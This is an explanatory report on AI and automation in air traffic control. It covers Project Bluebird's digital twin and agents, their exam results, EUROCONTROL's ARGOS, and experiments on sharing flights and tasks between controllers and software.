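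NATS runs the project with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. At the start of the partnership, NATS described the goal as the world's first AI system to control a section of airspace in live trials. NATS's *Project Bluebird* page gives a more modest aim, agents that can help and potentially advise controllers. According to IBTimes UK, Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, planned to run live "shadow trials" by the end of the project in 2026. In a shadow trial, agents work out instructions from live traffic data while controllers handle the actual aircraft. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, January 2026) still listed a shadow trial of one sector among the project's aims.

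### A copy of London's airspace

The agents work in a digital twin, a simulation that reproduces real airspace from operational data. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the twin, which covers the 32 en-route sectors of the London control centre and draws on NATS's records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. A user chooses a sector to simulate, and traffic everywhere else follows recorded or live data. When a flight comes under the chosen sector's control, the twin starts to calculate its movements so that the flight responds to the agent's instructions. These are the usual ones, such as a heading, a level, a speed, a direct route or a change of frequency.

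If simulated aircraft always flew exactly as predicted, a learning agent could memorise their paths and then do badly with real traffic. The twin therefore varies each aircraft's speed and its rate of climb or descent within the range that NATS has recorded for that aircraft type. It also gives the agent a wind forecast but moves the aircraft with a different wind, which is hidden from the agent.

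The twin can also make a single best prediction, which Pepper and colleagues compared with that of a standard industry model on a week of traffic from July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the twin's average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet a minute, against 1,009 for the standard model. Even the smaller error, if it lasted a minute, would use up more than half of the 1,000-foot separation minimum. No controller, human or software, can safely rely on such a prediction alone, which supports NATS's preference for instructions that stay safe by themselves.

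So far the twin's main practical use has been to assess people. NATS (2026) announced that a platform based on the twin had helped assess applicants for controller training in autumn 2025.

### How Hawk and Falcon choose instructions

Hawk follows a decision tree of rules, which its developers built by interviewing controllers, studying training materials and discussing practice exercises with instructors. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart and resolves conflicts. A second set, applied next, is meant to shorten each flight's path and reduce the time it spends below its cruising level. When two aircraft have to swap levels, for example, Hawk may turn both slightly so that they pass at a safe distance while one climbs and the other descends.

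Falcon instead searches for a plan that keeps aircraft separated, gets each one to its agreed exit and adds as little distance as possible. It represents each aircraft's path through the sector as a series of points, each with a flight level. The search method, an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES, generates a batch of random variations on the current plan, scores them, and concentrates the next batch around the best ones.

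The two methods can produce different instructions in the same situation. In the crossing described at the start, a rule learned from a controller would stop the airliner's climb at 31,000 feet. An optimiser might select the uninterrupted climb with a later turn, because that plan keeps the aircraft apart throughout, unless its scoring penalises the plan for depending on the turn.

### Machine Basic Training

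Carvell and colleagues argue that most academic research on automating air traffic control has solved a simplified problem, chosen to suit the technology. To get closer to the real problem, they adapted the NATS college's five-month basic course, which follows the regulator's requirements. Trainees practise in about 30 simulator exercises set in Medway, a fictional sector, and then take exercises they have not seen before. The machine version, Machine Basic Training, reproduces both kinds of exercise in the digital twin.

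The course assesses six competencies. The researchers began with the 39 training objectives that practical exercises can test, and held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide which ones the agents should meet. They left out two of the competencies, communication and human factors. Human factors covers a trainee's attitude to training and resilience after mistakes. These have no obvious equivalent in software, but the researchers intend to work on one later.

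Each agent controlled traffic in three half-hour runs while an instructor watched and wrote a report. The instructor graded every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A certified assessor then considered the reports together and judged each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass, and there is no numerical pass mark. A small isolated error rarely fails a candidate, but a repeated flaw in technique may.

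| Competency | What it covers | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeping aircraft apart, with instructions that stay safe if none follow | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Well-judged turns, climbs and descents | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Foreseeing conflicts and preparing for them | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
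| Coordination | Delivering aircraft to the next sector as agreed | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Communication | Radio phraseology and use of the frequency | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Human factors | Attitude, resilience and similar qualities | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

### Whether the instructors agree

Because the grades depend on judgement, Carvell and colleagues tested whether instructors agreed on them. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Spearman's rho, which measures how similarly two instructors rank the runs, averaged 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64. When the researchers repeatedly shuffled the scores at random, agreement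 was far lower, so chance does not explain the result.

The two figures are almost the same piece of evidence. With $m$ instructors and no tied ranks, the average rho follows directly from W:

$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

With seven instructors, a W of 0.64 gives an average rho of 0.58, very close to the reported value. Agreement was therefore moderate, enough to identify clear strengths and weaknesses but leaving some doubt about a borderline pass. More encouragingly, the instructors agreed about as well on the agents as on the trainees, though unfamiliar machine behaviour could easily have divided them. But they could all agree and still overlook a weakness that is common in software and rare in people.

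The simulation also had to match the college's exercises, because a small inaccuracy might remove a conflict that the examiners had planted. The researchers replayed trainees' instructions in the twin and compared the resulting flight paths with the originals. In the three assessed exercises, between 92% and 100% of aircraft stayed within half the separation minimum of their original paths, and the researchers checked the others by hand.

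### Why neither agent passed

On Hawk's first attempt, three aircraft missed their agreed exit levels, one of them by enough to involve two other sectors. Hawk's developers read the assessor's comments and changed the rules so that it gave exit levels more priority, found conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position sooner. In August every aircraft left at the right level. Falcon had already done well on coordination in January because its developers had made the exit conditions a fixed requirement of every plan.

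Hawk's progress shows how useful detailed comments from experts can be, but Hawk may not do as well on new exercises. Carvell and colleagues mention only three assessed exercises, so Hawk was probably reassessed on the same ones after its developers had learned what went wrong the first time.

Both agents failed on safety even though neither let any two aircraft come closer than the minimum. The assessor found several situations in which Falcon had not ensured separation. Hawk issued one unsafe clearance and failed to ensure separation six times. In these situations, a slow pilot response or a change in the wind might have brought the aircraft too close together.

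Both agents would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only losses of separation, but three half-hour runs are too short for that result to show much. Even an agent that lost separation twice an hour on average would have a 5% chance of getting through 90 minutes without doing so, by the formula used earlier for NATS's flight-plan software. The instructors learned much more by judging how the agents kept aircraft apart. This is the best argument for having experts examine such software, and it applies equally to more advanced agents.

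Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk as close to a passing grade and write that current agents are nearing human proficiency in routine scenarios. Hawk satisfied three of the four competencies it was assessed on, but the one it did not satisfy matters most. Even a human trainee who passes needs further training before working as a controller.

In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Cannon explained the first results in more technical terms. The developers had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam in real time, and it then struggled with long-term planning. He concluded that the design was sound and the problem was processing power. Faster computing would probably improve planning, but developers would still have to write an agent's rules or scoring so that it prefers instructions that stay safe without a follow-up.

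### What a pass would show about surprise events

If a later version of Hawk passed the exam, it would show that it can separate ordinary traffic with sound technique, but the exam does not test many of the resources that controllers use in a crisis. The researchers fixed agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance, and agents could not resolve a conflict by asking a neighbour for help. In the thunderstorm example, an agent under exam conditions would have had only the two descents, because it could not have asked the next sector to accept a turn east.

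The exam also removes the limits of radio. Agents send typed commands straight to the simulator, which accepts several at once, while a real frequency carries one voice at a time. A rush of calls from pilots, which can overwhelm a controller during a storm, therefore cannot make an agent fall behind. The agent also does not have to notice when a pilot reads an instruction back wrongly, or deal with an aircraft whose transponder has failed.

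Leaving these out was reasonable, because the researchers wanted to test the core task first and some of the omissions save a lot of engineering. But even an exam that covered every objective would consist of exercises that specialists had designed to be solvable, and none would contain a fundamental surprise. When a human trainee passes, NATS can assume she has many abilities that the exam does not test, such as knowing what smoke in a cabin means, understanding why a frightened pilot may not answer, and being able to telephone someone. Software may pass the same exam without any of these abilities.

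Human controllers qualify without having to show that they can handle fundamental surprises, so requiring this of software would be a double standard. It would be fairer to test software for the general abilities that people bring to such events and that it may lack. The twin could already support some of these tests. According to Pepper and colleagues, users can simulate incursions, radio failures and cabin decompressions, though they must set up each one by hand. The simulated pilots can also respond late or misunderstand an instruction.

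The project has gone further with one kind of abnormal event, the loss of communication. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, a rule-based agent that tests every plan in the twin before it issues any instruction. Mallard simulates the plan with different winds, with slow pilots, and with a 15-minute loss of communication in which every aircraft continues on its last clearance. If two aircraft come too close in any of these simulations, Mallard tries a standard solution for that pair and simulates the whole sector again to check whether the solution has created a conflict elsewhere. Kent and colleagues warn that simpler rule-based agents can miss such knock-on effects.

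This addresses the weakness that the assessor found in Hawk and Falcon. It would also help if Mallard failed, because the controller taking over would have up to 15 minutes of safe clearances, compared with ten in the earlier example. This would add to her buffer, provided that the simulated aircraft behave like the real ones.

Mallard has resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios, and UK controllers have reviewed its approach, but it has not yet gone through the full assessment. It depends on airspace with fixed GPS-guided lanes, which reduce its choices to a manageable number of lanes, levels and speeds. If a storm blocked several lanes at once and pilots asked to fly between them, Mallard would lose much of the structure that makes its search possible.

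### Supervising an agent or taking its advice

Even a very good agent would need a role in the control room. Procter and Rouncefield see two likely roles for it, based on their study of two UK operations rooms. In the first, the agent controls the sector and the controller steps in if a proposed action seems wrong. In the second, the controller keeps control of the sector and accepts or rejects the agent's recommendations.

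In both roles the controller has to judge whether the agent is right. Controllers judge their present tools by comparing them with one another and remembering the exceptions. They also know roughly how each tool works, so they can guess where it will go wrong, and they are trained never to base a decision on tools alone.

Some of these habits would transfer to Hawk, since a controller could learn its rules, but they would transfer less well to an agent whose method nobody can easily explain. Comparing tools could also become less informative. Pepper and colleagues suggest that both agents and controllers could use the twin's flight-path predictions. If the agent and the controller's conflict detector relied on the same wrong prediction, they would agree but both be wrong, much as NATS's primary and backup systems both misread the same flight plan.

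Controllers also adjust to one another. Because they trust the training, they assume at first that a qualified colleague is competent, then refine this view over months of working together. An exam pass might give controllers similar initial trust in an agent, but if its developers updated it every few weeks, controllers would have to keep revising what they had learned about it. Procter and Rouncefield want interfaces that help controllers judge an agent's reliability as they work, so that people do not have to do all the adapting.

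Controllers are at greater risk of losing skill in the supervising role. A UK controller must work 14 hours a month on a sector to stay qualified on it, which is less than two eight-hour shifts. A provider could therefore let an agent run the sector for most of the month and still meet the requirement. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotation and continued hands-on work as remedies. These seem sensible, but a controller whose 14 hours were all quiet would get little practice at handling storms.

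Their paper is a short preliminary account that omits the number of controllers and the hours of observation, and it is part of Project Bluebird's own research. It is a good source on how controllers treat their current tools. Its claims about agents are informed predictions, because nobody in either room was working with one.

### ARGOS

EUROCONTROL's centre in Maastricht, which controls the upper airspace over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and north-west Germany, is developing a system called ARGOS for actual use. According to the *ARGOS Factsheet*, the system will show controllers the conflict-free solutions, propose the best ones, and carry them out by itself under certain conditions, such as night traffic.

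The Maastricht centre has an unusual strategy for avoiding the problems of supervision. Hendrickx's *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC* compares two ways to reach full automation. A centre could gradually automate more functions for all traffic, but it would inevitably pass through a stage in which software makes the decisions and people monitor them. Or it could fully automate basic traffic early and expand from there. Maastricht chose the second way to skip the monitoring stage. Controllers would keep the complex traffic, with software to help them make and carry out decisions.

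ARGOS has to act when it predicts that two aircraft will be too close together. To allow for uncertainty, it requires more distance for predictions further ahead. The minimum is 5 nautical miles now, 6 miles one minute ahead and 8 miles eight minutes ahead. ARGOS uses hand-built rules to make its decisions, though Hendrickx also lists machine-learning models that predict aircraft speeds and rates of climb.

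This plan answers part of the case against automation. Controllers who handle complex traffic all day stay in practice on the difficult tasks, and Hendrickx also expects them to have more time for simulator training. But deciding which traffic is basic is difficult. As with the handover at SESAR's level 4, the software may not recognise that a situation has gone beyond its limits.

Software that monitored the airspace continuously could easily have prevented the Überlingen collision by separating the two aircraft in the minutes before the controller acted. But it would have needed reliable data, and other safeguards were already out of action that night. If ARGOS worked alone at night and then failed, the centre would also have to find a controller when the fewest are on duty.

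ARGOS was still in development in mid-2026. EUROCONTROL's *Provision of time-based support for the Human Machine Interface (HMI) Programmer services* (2026) invited bids, due by 22 June, to supply a programmer for its interface. The centre is still planning for a future with controllers, and in January EUROCONTROL (2026) announced plans to recruit more than 100 student controllers there over the coming years.

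### Whether machines could handle surprises better than people

Machines may eventually handle unexpected events better than controllers do. A controller might meet only a few serious emergencies in a career, but an agent could train on them continuously. The twin can simulate a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so a hundred computers could simulate 35,000 days of traffic, or about 96 years, in a week. Developers could put an emergency into every day. An agent that was already controlling the traffic would also not need to rebuild its picture of the traffic when something went wrong. It could check all 153 pairs among 18 aircraft at once, and fatigue and fear would not affect it.

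If this worked, it would undermine the main argument for keeping people in control. In the earlier invented comparison, active controllers mishandled 10 routine conflicts and 20% of surprises. Software that mishandled 4 routine conflicts and 15% of surprises would fail less often no matter how many surprises occurred, and handing control to a person would increase failures.

Simulated practice should help an agent most with situational surprises, because developers can simulate a storm that turns or a radio that fails. It helps less when the simulation itself contains the error. If nobody knows that a weather feed can lag, nobody will simulate the lag, and the agent will see only up-to-date displays however long it trains. People do not always handle these cases well either. In 2023, NATS's engineers lost hours by treating a faulty flight plan as a failed component. They eventually reached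 someone who could work out the cause, and an agent would need some equivalent way to question its own data and ask for help.

The results of Hawk and Falcon are weak evidence about the limits of what machines can do. The project has built five agents, including some that learn by trial and error, but its two rounds of exams in 2025 covered only the rule-based and optimising ones. Kent and colleagues note that learning agents often issue a stream of tiny corrections that would overwork pilots, although Project Bluebird has a method for combining these into single instructions. Language models might provide the general knowledge that Hawk lacks, such as what smoke in a cabin implies, but they might also give confident wrong answers, and a controller would have little time to check whether an answer was right. The project already uses language models to turn written descriptions into traffic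 scenarios, which could make it much easier to test agents on unusual events.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* reports that controllers working with an AI system from the German Aerospace Center handled up to 25% more simulated traffic than a sector's current maximum. This is evidence about workload, and a team could manage the extra traffic without being any better prepared for an event that nobody had planned for.

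Project Bluebird could test the question fairly directly. Its instructors have already scored comparable human and machine runs, and were about as consistent with one as with the other. An outside group could choose several abnormal events and keep them secret from the agents' developers. Qualified controllers and agents would face the same events without warning, and instructors would grade recordings that did not reveal whether a person or an agent was in control. Some controllers should supervise an agent first and take over halfway through, because a provider that automates a sector will depend on people who can do this.

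## Designs in which controllers and software share the traffic

Procter and Rouncefield saw two likely roles for Project Bluebird's agents: running a sector under supervision, or advising the controller who runs it. Other researchers want controllers and software to work on the same sector at the same time. They hope this would let providers handle more flights with the same staff, while controllers still handled enough traffic themselves to stay in practice. Whether it does depends largely on how the two divide the work and how quickly a controller can take back a flight or a task.

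### Dividing the flights instead of the tasks

Most plans for automation, including SESAR's levels, divide the work by task. Until the software can issue instructions itself, the controller has to check its proposals. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024) point out in *Flight-Based Control Allocation* that this can take her as long as working out her own solution, or longer, so the automation may not save her much work.

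They propose instead that the software have full control of some flights and the controller full control of the rest, so that neither has to wait for the other. Tisza works at EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, which plans a similar division for ARGOS.

In the crossing described at the start, the controller might keep the airliner that is climbing to 34,000 feet and leave the aircraft cruising at 32,000 feet to the software. The two aircraft are on conflicting paths, so someone has to be responsible for the pair and know what will happen to both.

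### Six controllers and an automated colleague

De Rooij and colleagues tested the idea in a simulator with six Maastricht controllers, who averaged almost 15 years of experience. Each worked for 90 minutes on the upper airspace over the Netherlands and part of Germany. The scenario contained 104 flights, with 15 to 30 present at a time. Maastricht's controllers currently handle 20 to 25 at a time in an area of that size.

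The software followed simple rules so that controllers could predict what it would do. It separated its own flights by changing their levels, and brought them to the agreed level before they left the sector. Unlike Bluebird's agents, it could not turn aircraft or give them shortcuts. Controllers had to resolve any conflict between the software's flights and their own.

As each flight approached, its colour on the screen suggested who should take it. The controller clicked on the flight's call sign and chose, and could reverse the choice at any time from the same menu. Nobody told the controllers what the suggestions were based on, and each of them worked with a different rule:

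| Controller | Flights suggested for the software | Share of flight time actually delegated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those changing level by more than 2,000 feet | 77% |
| 2 | Those changing level by 2,000 feet or less | 85% |
| 3 | Those in the Jever sector | 60% |
| 4 | Those in the Delta sector | 88% |
| 5 | None | 80% |
| 6 | All | 77% |

Almost all the controllers departed from the suggested allocation. Controller 5 delegated most of the traffic, though this was not suggested, and controller 6 kept almost a quarter of the traffic when the suggestion was to keep none. Only controller 3 tried to follow the rule, and still delegated 46% of the flight time in the sector that was supposed to stay manual.

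When deciding what to delegate, the controllers looked mainly at the surrounding traffic and the type of flight. They readily delegated aircraft that were just passing through at one level. With other flights, they often handled the difficult part themselves, such as a climb through traffic, and delegated the rest. Each rule had only one controller, so the experiment cannot show which rule works best. But it suggests that a fixed allocation based on a flight's level change or location would often misassign flights between controller and software, because a flight can be difficult for five minutes and easy for the next ten.

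Letting the controller change which flights the software handles preserves her degrees of freedom, but it also gives her another decision to make. With 104 flights in about an hour and a half, she has to decide roughly once a minute whether she or the software takes a new flight, and then reconsider as the traffic changes. Most of the six participants would have welcomed software that allocated the flights for them, if it did so better than the experiment's rules.

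The controllers had manual control for only 23% of the flight time but issued 51% of the instructions. This is encouraging for a design meant to keep them in practice, but it happened partly because the software was so limited. Controllers had to give every turn and shortcut themselves, and said they would have delegated more flights if the software could have given shortcuts. De Rooij and colleagues recommend that future software perform all of a controller's tasks, so that controllers don't have to keep stepping in. That would save work but remove much of the practice these controllers got.

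A controller who is free to delegate can delegate too much. Controller 4 claimed to be comfortable with only monitoring, and at one point had handed over almost the entire airspace to the automation. After about an hour, this controller began redirecting flights by hand to "test" the automation, which de Rooij and colleagues suspect was a sign of boredom. On a quiet night, a tired controller could easily choose the passive role that Willems and Truitt found harmful to awareness. A provider might therefore want to set a minimum share of manual flights, though this would reduce the controller's freedom.

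### Conflicts between the controller's flights and the software's

Delegating more flights did not noticeably reduce the workload that the controllers reported. It was low throughout, partly because nobody had to talk on the radio, and the controllers were still giving half of the instructions. Another likely reason is that delegating a flight does not relieve the controller of every conflict the flight might be in. If the software has $m$ of the $n$ flights in a sector, it is responsible for both aircraft in only

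$$\frac{m(m-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

of the possible pairs, which is roughly the square of its share of the flights. Suppose it has 16 of 21 flights, about the average in the experiment. There are 210 pairs, of which the software looks after 120. The controller is responsible for the other 90, even though she has only five flights. If she delegates 11 flights, about half, the software looks after 55 pairs and she still has 155.

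Most pairs of flights never come close to each other, so these numbers overstate the work. But they show why taking half of the flights away from a controller does not halve what she has to watch. She still has to keep track of the software's flights to manage her own.

The six controllers found this difficult. All of them paid less attention to the delegated flights, though they knew they remained responsible for them. Overall, they judged that the automation had made their awareness somewhat worse, though still acceptable. One was surprised by an alert about a conflict between one of his flights and a delegated one. He had missed the delegated flight because it came out of "a sea of blue aircraft", blue being the colour of the software's flights. This was a single incident, but it occurred in a simulation without wind, slow pilots or emergencies, and with software that never made a mistake.

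Designers could make the software responsible for these mixed conflicts, but it would then have to predict the controller's plan. Otherwise the two might react to each other, for instance by both descending their aircraft to the same level. Another solution, which De Rooij and colleagues favour, is to assign flights that are likely to interact together, either to the controller or to the software. This would leave far fewer mixed conflicts on an ordinary day. In a thunderstorm, however, flights from different parts of the sector would suddenly have to use the same gap in the weather, and the controller would have to reallocate flights while also reorganising the traffic.

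### Who starts a handover

In the Maastricht experiment, only the controller could move a flight from one side to the other. Hunger and Theis (2025), in *Importance of Delegation and Redelegation in Human-Autonomy-Teamed Air Traffic Control*, describe a prototype from the German Aerospace Center, DLR, in which the software can also start a transfer. It allows four:

- **Delegation:** the controller gives the software a flight. The option is unavailable if the software cannot handle the flight or is not allowed to.
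- **Cancel delegation:** the controller takes the flight back, with immediate effect.
- **Request delegation:** the software offers to take a flight, and gets it only if the controller agrees.
- **Redelegation:** the software returns a flight to the controller and shows the reason.

Of these, only redelegation can give a controller work she did not choose, so Hunger and Theis describe it as time-critical.

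Seven controllers from the German and Austrian providers tried the prototype at a workshop in autumn 2024. They worked in groups of two or three, with one person operating the system while the others watched and discussed it. Each scenario lasted about five minutes and focused on one kind of transfer. Afterwards the controllers filled in a standard usability questionnaire. Their average ratings for practical qualities, such as how easy and supportive the system was, ranged from 1.4 to 1.9 on a scale from −3 to 3, where scores above 0.8 count as positive.

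Hunger and Theis conclude that the delegation process is user-friendly, but the ratings don't show that controllers could take over when surprised. The radar display worked but the software controller did not, so the researchers had divided the flights between controller and software in advance. The controllers knew the session was about handovers, had colleagues beside them watching the same screen, and had not spent hours trusting the system. In the questionnaire, they rated how pleasant and practical the system was to use. To learn whether controllers can take over, researchers would have to measure how long a controller takes to notice a returned flight, understand its situation and give a safe instruction.

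In the interviews, some controllers said they noticed that a flight had come back to them only when they examined the display closely. If that happens in a short session focused on handovers, it could easily happen in a busy sector. The controllers also wanted fewer clicks, more visible information in the flight labels, and a clear explanation of why the software had returned a flight. Hunger and Theis acknowledge the limits of the scenarios and plan to test the process in realistic, changing traffic.

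The controllers' answers about when the software should return a flight are more revealing than the usability scores. All seven wanted flights back in an emergency or when the software had difficulty resolving a conflict. Five also wanted back any aircraft affected by weather. These requests are reasonable for a single flight, but a storm affects many at once. As an invented example, suppose the controller has eight flights and the software has twelve, six of which need a route around the clouds. The software returns all six within two minutes. If the controller needs 30 seconds to find each one a route and give the instruction, she gets three minutes of extra work in two minutes, while her own eight flights also need attention. This is a version of the left-over strategy in which the difficult flights all reach the controller together.

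A safer rule would have the software return flights gradually, or keep those it can still handle. The controllers agreed fairly well on an order, with aircraft in conflict first and coordination and pilot requests later. But this order is only useful if the software recognises the problem early.

In the 206-second illustration, if the software searches for a solution for two minutes before giving up, the controller gets the two aircraft back with 86 seconds left. In the thunderstorm example, she needed 30 seconds to notice and speak, and the aircraft needed another minute to change level. That adds up to 90 seconds, so even the correct instruction would come too late. The software would therefore have to give up sooner and would sometimes return conflicts it could have solved.

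Only one of the seven controllers said they would delegate a flight when overloaded. Six would delegate routine work, and six would delegate a flight that was only passing through, after resolving its conflicts. This suggests that controllers might not use the software to relieve overload, even if its designers intend it for that. Handing over a flight takes attention, and an overloaded controller has little to spare. Delegating early could still help, because the controller would have fewer flights when the difficult period began.

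### An assistant that responds to the controller's state

CODA, the SESAR-funded assistant, is designed to act before a controller is overloaded. It divides routine tasks, instead of flights, between the controller and the software, and changes the division as the situation changes. Researchers call this adaptive automation.

Veyrié and colleagues explain how CODA would decide. It rates the traffic, the controller's task load and her need for support as low (1), medium (2) or high (3). The estimate of her need for support comes from measurements such as heart activity, brain signals and eye movements. CODA makes each rating for the present and for the near future, and combines the two:

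$$S = w_{\text{now}}X_{\text{now}} + w_{\text{soon}}X_{\text{soon}}, \qquad w_{\text{now}} + w_{\text{soon}} = 1$$

It then uses the highest of the three scores. Above one threshold, it recommends tasks it could take over. Above a higher threshold, it takes them over unless the controller objects.

For example, if the two weights were equal and the thresholds were 2.2 and 2.8 (invented numbers), medium traffic that was about to become high would score 2.5, so CODA would begin making recommendations before the busy period started. To stop CODA from switching back and forth, the designers use lower thresholds for reducing automation than for increasing it, and require conditions to last for a minimum time before CODA changes mode.

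The estimate of the controller's state combines workload, stress, fatigue and vigilance into a single rating. This is a weakness because these problems can need opposite remedies. A controller with too much to do needs relief, but one who is drowsy because nothing is happening may need more to do. The brain–computer interface simulator described earlier gave tasks back to controllers when their vigilance fell. CODA's formula could take tasks away in the same situation. Veyrié and colleagues write that a high need for support can justify more automation when traffic or task load is also high. The problem would be smaller if CODA enforced this as a strict condition.

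When CODA has no reliable estimate of the controller's state, for example because a sensor has failed, it is not allowed to take over tasks on its own initiative and can at most recommend them. The rule is cautious, but it means she could lose help during a busy period. The loss would be tolerable because the tasks are routine, such as preparing a change of transponder code, and she is already separating the aircraft herself. If the same rule governed software that separated aircraft, a loose electrode could suddenly leave her with several more flights to handle.

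Much of the design relies on expert opinion. Marsman, Lingam and colleagues developed the fourteen adaptation strategies in *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)* from the research literature and interviews with operational experts. Veyrié and colleagues collected 215 judgements from project partners, students and controllers on whether automation should increase, decrease or stay the same in a given situation. They treat these judgements as a starting point for adjusting the rules, not as evidence that the rules would be acceptable in operation.

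CODA announced improvements in workload, stress and fatigue in its final trials, which included a small simulation and an exercise with controllers, but the announcement gives no figures. Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, classifies CODA at technology readiness level 2, which on the usual nine-level scale means that researchers have formulated a concept but have not yet demonstrated it in realistic conditions. The trial results are a reason to continue the research, but they don't show that a provider could safely put more flights in a sector.

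The project's long-term plans also go beyond the routine tasks that Veyrié and colleagues allow. CODA's *Operational services and environment description (OSED)* (2024), which IFATCA approved as one of the project's partners, assumes that reliable AI assistants will eventually handle complex tasks, including making and carrying out decisions. It also assumes that employers will be allowed to assess controllers' mental states in real time. If controllers refused the monitoring, CODA could still respond to traffic and task load, but it would lose the feature that distinguishes it from simpler adaptive systems.

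### Seconds to object, minutes to prepare

Veyrié and colleagues held three workshops in Toulouse to find out under what conditions controllers would accept an assistant like CODA. The participants were eight controllers who worked as instructors, each with more than 15 years of experience, and a few students. In its most active mode, the CODA prototype gave controllers five seconds to object before it took over a task. The controllers at the last workshop found this much too short and suggested that ten seconds would be better and fifteen better still.

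Even ten seconds may not be enough, because a controller could spend most of that time giving an instruction and listening to the pilot's readback, and CODA is most likely to be in this mode when she is busiest. Asking for her approval first avoids the problem, because nothing happens if she doesn't respond. But then she has to respond to every proposal before getting any help, which adds work when the assistant is supposed to remove it.

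The controllers proposed a useful compromise in which they could take a task back at any time before CODA started on it, even after the time for objecting had passed. Veyrié and colleagues adopted this as a requirement. Once CODA has started, taking the task back no longer cancels the action, and the controller has to correct any mistake through normal procedures. Correcting a mistake afterwards would be a weak safeguard for an instruction to climb or turn, because the aircraft may already have moved.

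The right to refuse also protects options that the software cannot detect. A controller may deliberately delay an instruction, perhaps to keep two landing sequences open or because a neighbouring sector has not answered yet. CODA can mistake this for an unfinished routine task and, by completing it, may remove one of her options without anyone noticing. Veyrié and colleagues therefore want to judge tasks by their context as well as their type. For example, CODA may suggest a speed change to smooth the traffic flow, but the same change belongs to the controller if its purpose is to separate two aircraft.

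Controllers need much more notice of a change of mode than of an individual task. They wanted to see mode changes five or six minutes ahead, because a change could affect their strategy, and they found three minutes uncomfortable. This preview protects a controller's margins by letting her reorganise her work before she has to. But its value depends on how accurate the prediction is, and she would get no preview of a change caused by a sudden storm or radio failure.

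### Advice that matches the controller's own style

A design can also leave every flight and task with the controller and only give her advice. She then keeps all her options, but the advice is useless if she ignores it or spends too long checking it. MAHALO, an earlier SESAR project that CODA builds on, studied two ways to make controllers more willing to accept advice on conflicts. The software could suggest the kind of solution a controller would choose herself, or it could show more of the reasoning behind its suggestions.

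Controllers differ in how they resolve conflicts. One might usually turn the aircraft further from the crossing point, while another prefers to change levels. Software can learn such habits from recordings of a controller's past decisions. According to De Rooij and colleagues, Westin and colleagues found in the project's 2022 experiment that matching advice to controllers' preferences and strategies affected acceptance more than transparency did. De Rooij and colleagues add that several studies in air traffic control have found only limited benefits from transparency.

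Advice matched to a controller's habits should save time, since she can check a familiar kind of solution faster than an unfamiliar one. It could add to her buffer without taking over her decisions. However, it is less likely to show her an option she had overlooked, which is when a second opinion would help her most. In the thunderstorm example, a controller who habitually turns aircraft may get two more suggestions to turn them, although a descent is the only action she can order without a neighbour's consent. Software that learned her habits on clear days would also have little information about what she does when half her sector is closed.

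Advice tailored to each controller could also make it harder for controllers to work together. De Rooij and colleagues raise the same concern about software that allocates flights to suit an individual. At the end of a shift, for example, a colleague takes over a sector that the controller and her software have been managing in her style. If the software then switches to the colleague's style, its next suggestions may not fit the plan already under way.

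Acceptance is also an incomplete measure of good advice. A controller should reject bad suggestions, so an explanation that helps her recognise a mistake would lower acceptance when it was most valuable. MAHALO's finding is a good reason not to rely on explanations to increase acceptance, but it does not settle whether they help controllers catch errors. To test that, researchers would have to include wrong advice and compare how often controllers reject it with and without an explanation.

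### How much to explain

Controllers in the trials asked for less explanation than one might expect. Those who worked with de Rooij and colleagues mostly wanted to see where the software would begin and end a climb or descent. Without this information, several took back control of flights before a descent to avoid a possible surprise, although they later reported that the software's actions had not surprised them. A small mark on the flight path showing these points might have made the takeovers unnecessary.

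The controllers in the CODA workshops also preferred brief information at the moment it mattered. Veyrié and colleagues turned their comments into a short list of what the display should show: what has changed, which flight or task it concerns, why it is happening now, what will happen next, and what the controller can do about it. The controller can ask for a fuller explanation. The workshop participants thought a simple warning such as "FATIGUE" would be enough to inform a controller about her own mental state, because continuous details could distract her.

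Designers limit the software's explanations because each one takes time to read and space on the screen. If a controller has to study the software's reasoning before each handover, she may be busier than if she had kept the task. But explanations can also be too brief. If the software fails and she has seen only "climb at this point," she will know where the aircraft is going but not that the climb was meant to avoid another aircraft that will arrive in six minutes.

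De Rooij and colleagues suggest reducing the need for communication through standing agreements, like those that neighbouring control units use today. For example, a rule might prevent the software from ever changing a flight's level within ten miles of the sector boundary, and the controller could rely on this without checking. Such rules make the software predictable, so it needs less attention, but they also limit what it can do in an unusual situation. The controller would therefore need a quick way to suspend them.

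### What the controller inherits when the software stops

The trials with shared flights tested neither a sudden failure of the software nor heavier traffic than controllers can already handle. What would happen in a failure therefore has to come from the designs themselves:

| Design | Who divides the work | How the controller takes work back | What she has to take over if the software stops |
|---|---|---|---|
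| Flight-based allocation | The controller, with suggestions | From a menu on the flight's label, at any time | All delegated flights |
| DLR's prototype | The controller, but the software may return flights | With one command, effective immediately | All delegated flights, possibly without a message |
| CODA | The software proposes or starts changes, and the controller can refuse | By objecting, or by reclaiming the task before CODA starts it | Routine tasks |
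| Matched advice | Nobody needs to, because the controller keeps all the work | She ignores the advice | The search for solutions |

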